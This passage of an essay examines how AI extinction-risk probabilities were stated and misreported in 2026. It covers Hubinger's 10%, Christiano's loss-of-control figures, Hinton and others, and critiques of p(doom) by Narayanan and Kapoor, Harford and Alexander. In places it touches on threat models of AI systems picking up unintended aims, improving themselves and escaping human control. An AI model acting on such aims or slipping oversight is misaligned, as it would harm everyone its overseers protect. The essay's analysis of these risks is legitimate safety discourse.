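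This is a more useful kind of modesty than adopting the average of other people's numbers. Gowers asks people who dismiss the risk to find out how their objections have been answered and then respond to those answers, without trying to persuade his readers of any particular position. A reader who accepts the book's conclusion should do the same with Collier and Kraus.

The side with more time and more writers can always add another reply, so having the last one doesn't prove it right. But following the replies can show a newcomer what the disagreement is about. In 2025 Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chess engine acts as if it wants to win, whatever it feels. A sceptic can reply that the engine's goals don't extend beyond the game, and a pessimist can point out that companies are now building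 agents to carry out long projects in the world. The disagreement is then about which aims an agent picks up in training and whether it keeps them in new situations, which researchers can investigate with experiments like those on Claude.

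## The 10% estimate of September 2026 and the objection to stating numbers

In September 2026 millions of people first encountered the argument about extinction as a number without any of these layers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

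### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon himself gave no probability. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the danger carry on because they fear a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that many executives tone this down for the press.

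Hubinger was talking about future systems. Gaydio quotes him as writing that "the risk from present models is low". He worried about AI using its abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which he said was happening faster than expected. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A BBC story republished by Nairobi Law Monthly pointed out that he did not explain how AI might attack humanity.

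Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suspected some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to sell shares. That explanation doesn't fit well with what the two men did. Coxon left the industry, and weeks before a planned share sale, Hubinger told potential investors that his employer couldn't yet solve its central safety problem. They were probably sincere, but their estimates could still be far too high.

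### How the number changed in the retelling

The decade in Hubinger's estimate ends in September 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's 2030 deadline and attributed the result to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then described it as a claim about 2030. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, got the year right but attributed the warning to Coxon, the researcher who quit. The title also misdescribes Coxon's job, since he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and not on safety.

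The change of date is large. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means about a 4.4% risk by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 means about a 22% risk by September 2036, more than twice Hubinger's minimum.

Reporters also often quote Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he told Axios in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That description could also fit a dictatorship or an engineered pandemic. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%.

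Paul Christiano's figures were similarly used to support a stronger claim than he had made. The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that if people lose control of a superintelligence, "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented this as support for a warning of extinction.

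Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He gave no timeframe.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
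| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |
| Christiano, September | 4% | Irreversible loss of control | One year |
| Christiano, September | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |

The figure for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, comes from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Shendruk's list also includes Sam Altman at "more than 0%", which excludes only a probability of zero. No two people in the table clearly answered the same question, so an average of their figures would mean very little.

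### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's neural networks. The day after Hubinger's post, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he also called an estimate of 1% silly. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, Hinton needs a separate reason to rule out 1%.

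Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. As 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

The car analogy is a good argument for caution if the risk is 10%, but it can't establish that figure. If Hinton chose the number to convey seriousness, other people shouldn't use it as data.

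Huang did not account for how Hinton arrived at his figure. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he usually gives 10% to 20% because many people he knows think the risk is smaller. So Hinton keeps the two credences that Lewis recommended, one based on his own judgment and one that defers to other people's views, and newspapers mostly print the second.

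### Gold and Harford on what a number suggests

Jake Gold, a software engineer, made the simplest objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argued that stating a number implies expertise and evidence. People who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The numbers come mostly from prior beliefs and judgement. Gold accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, and he thinks it is reasonable to warn the public without a made-up number.

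Gold adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019, but this does little to support Gold's argument. If no field can predict extinction, forty years of experience wouldn't help either, and Hinton's 10% estimate is based on no more data than Hubinger's.

Words probably wouldn't mislead people less than numbers, either. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Coxon had already done what Gold later advised, and within two days a journalist had supplied him with a number.

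The economist Tim Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work when the outcome is everybody's death. Harford doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or preventing disaster.

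He also argues that a forecast can be accurate and still useless. Planners at a mainframe computer maker once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't ask what kinds of machines would supply it, which turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't tell from a perfectly accurate p(doom) whether to guard against terrorists with engineered viruses or AI systems that escape control. This is a good reason to break a number down, as Carlsmith did, and to describe scenarios alongside it.

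It is hard to judge whether Hubinger's number started the wrong conversation. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited it when he called for an international treaty on AI, which is the kind of discussion Harford wants. But much of the other coverage got the date or the speaker wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

The fullest version of the objection appeared earlier, in a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that stating a probability is not enough to justify believing it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. Governments have a particular duty to give reasons, because their policies burden people who may reasonably disagree. A rule against publishing powerful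 models for anyone to download, for example, would hurt companies and researchers who rely on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor then look for something that could justify an estimate, starting with past frequencies. An insurer can price a driver's policy because millions of similar drivers have had accidents at a known rate. Forecasters of AI risk have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They grant that no reference class is perfect and that AI risk differs from insurance only in degree. But the difference is large, since the reference classes in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate gave forecasts from 1% to 83%.

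A theory can sometimes give a probability without a record of past cases. Nobody needs to roll a die repeatedly to learn that each face has one chance in six, and astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. But the danger from AI depends on future research and on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has equations for those. A calculation like Carlsmith's looks like a theory, but each of its six probabilities is a judgement.

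That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the extinction risk estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed at least a hundredfold. They read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They conclude that forecasters of extinction "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

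A good record on other questions doesn't show that forecasters can estimate the chances of rare events, because scores measure that skill poorly. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster always says q, the error adds (q − p)² to her average score. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% overestimates the danger tenfold but adds only 0.00008, so a forecaster could make this mistake for her whole career and still rank among the best.

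Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it. They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, rather than ignore the risk.

Most of this argument is sound, except for the claim that everyone's hunches are equally reliable. The tournament's AI experts did clearly better than its superforecasters at predicting the speed of AI progress, which matters a great deal to a forecast for the next ten years. But the experts have no such record on whether people would lose control of AI, so their advantage covers only part of the question.

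### From "normal technology" to the missing quadrant

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own expectations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took factories decades to use well because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions adapt, and humans to remain in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because a failure at one of them could then do more harm.

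Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and will stay under human control as it does. Anyone who believes this must think extinction by 2036 very unlikely, so their argument implies a forecast. But they don't give a number, so a reader can't tell whether they think the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

They changed their emphasis in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. The three now call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call resilience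 the most neglected defence.

The new position reflects a year in which AI research sped up. But because it leaves out numbers, nobody can tell whether the three now think a catastrophe is more likely, or by how much. When Christiano raised his estimate for the coming year from 4% to about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, everybody could see that he had changed his mind and ask him why.

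### The defence of subjective probabilities

Scott Alexander answered many of these complaints in *In continued defense of non-frequentist probabilities*, published a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay. Frequentists treat a probability as the rate at which something happens over many trials, so for them it makes no sense to give one for an event that can happen only once. Alexander defends using probabilities for degrees of belief as well.

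One of his arguments is that the numbers are convenient. People constantly call one thing unlikely and another even less likely, and percentages let them make such comparisons precisely enough to be understood. Even people who reject the numbers make these comparisons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the fears are overblown, says that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but he also calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports.

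Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows, and isn't supposed to. A woman about to toss a fair coin gives heads a 50% chance. If she knows that a second coin is biased, but not in which direction, she should give heads 50% there too. After ten heads in a row from each coin, her estimate for the fair coin is still 50%, while Laplace's rule raises her estimate for the other to 11/12, or 92%. So the same number can be based on a lot of evidence or almost none, and a careful speaker will mention which.

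Christiano wrote in a footnote that his figures stated "subjective beliefs" and did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. This answers Gold's complaint about implied evidence, at least for readers who see the footnote. The later rise from 4% to 10% shortened the odds against a takeover from 24 to 1 to 9 to 1. Evidence only 2.7 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't would justify that change, and METR's findings on the pace of AI research came out between the two estimates.

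Finally, Alexander argues that subjective probabilities work. Each election or war happens only once, yet good forecasters are well calibrated about such events. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still reject the estimates of extinction, because nobody can check whether skill at forecasting elections and wars extends to forecasting extinction.

Hubinger's 10% is a credence rather than a measured frequency. Astronomers used the same kind of number in February 2025, when they put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. A few days later, after more observations, they lowered it to close to zero. The asteroid's path had not changed, and 3.1% was not the rate at which similar asteroids had hit the Earth. The number described what astronomers knew, and it was useful because it gave them a reason to keep looking. But they calculated it from the orbits that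 fitted their measurements. Any other astronomer could have repeated that calculation, while nobody can do the same with Hubinger's 10%.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander shows that Hubinger is justified in stating his belief as a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that the number gives a legislator no reason to share it.

### What a range of 1% to 30% can decide

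Someone who finds every single figure too precise can give a range. Suppose a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 30% and can't narrow it further. A measure is worth taking if the chance is higher than

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Let the loss from a catastrophe be 1,000, and let three possible measures have these invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking above |
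| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing of new models | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| A one-year delay | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| A permanent ban | 400 | 80% | 50% |

The range is enough to decide two of the three questions, because testing is worth its cost even at 1% and a ban isn't worth its cost even at 30%. It isn't enough to decide on the delay, which depends on whether the chance is above or below 10%. The government has to find that out, but it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 15% or 25%.

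The table also shows that a government's policies imply an estimate even if it refuses to state one. A government that requires testing but rejects the delay is acting as if the chance lies between 0.5% and 10%. Alexander accused Cowen of taking "no estimate" to mean "no danger", a mistake that leads to acting as if the chance were below 0.5%. If ministers state the range their policy implies, other people can challenge it.

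Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer, which is that the other columns are guesses too. If a year's delay removed only 3% of the risk, it would be justified only by a p(doom) above 33%, which is outside the range. If the delay let a less careful rival get ahead, it might remove none of the risk, and then no p(doom) could justify it. So a better estimate of what a measure would achieve can be more useful than a better estimate of p(doom). This also supports Harford's wish to talk about something else, though making the decision still requires at least a rough idea of the risk.

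### Is 10% a modest claim?

Hubinger's figure sounds restrained next to MIRI's 90%. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That would explain why so many people choose it, including Hinton, Nanda and, in 1939, Fermi. But uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 10%, just as it didn't lead to Alexander's 50% for the bloxors. Hubinger also wrote "more than", so his statement is consistent with Yudkowsky's higher estimate.

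Whether deference supports Hubinger's estimate depends on whose opinions count. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, so Hubinger may be close to the consensus around him. He is far from the consensus outside the labs. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives at least five times that chance to a much worse outcome in less than half the time. He may know things about unreleased models that the panel doesn't. Lewis would ask him to show the panel his evidence and see whether its members changed their estimates, but Anthropic's secrecy limits how much he can show.

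Discounting for doubt about each step doesn't make 10% look especially cautious either. If the argument has six equally doubtful steps, each needs a probability of about 68% for the conclusion to reach 10%, and all six must happen within ten years. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate allowed almost fifty years. But someone who found MIRI's reasoning convincing and then discounted it heavily because it is untested could also arrive at 10%. Hubinger's post doesn't show which way he reached his estimate.

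If modesty requires suspending judgment, giving any number is immodest. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, though it credits Hubinger with at least making clear that he meant killing all humans. But by the same standard, it is also immodest to decline to estimate the risk and then treat it as negligible.

Hubinger could have kept his figure and still made a more modest statement by saying how far he had allowed for other people's views and what evidence would change his mind. Christiano came closer to this when he called his 4% and 15% "all-things-considered" estimates, gave each a deadline, and warned that they might not be stable. Ten weeks later he had raised the first to 10%.
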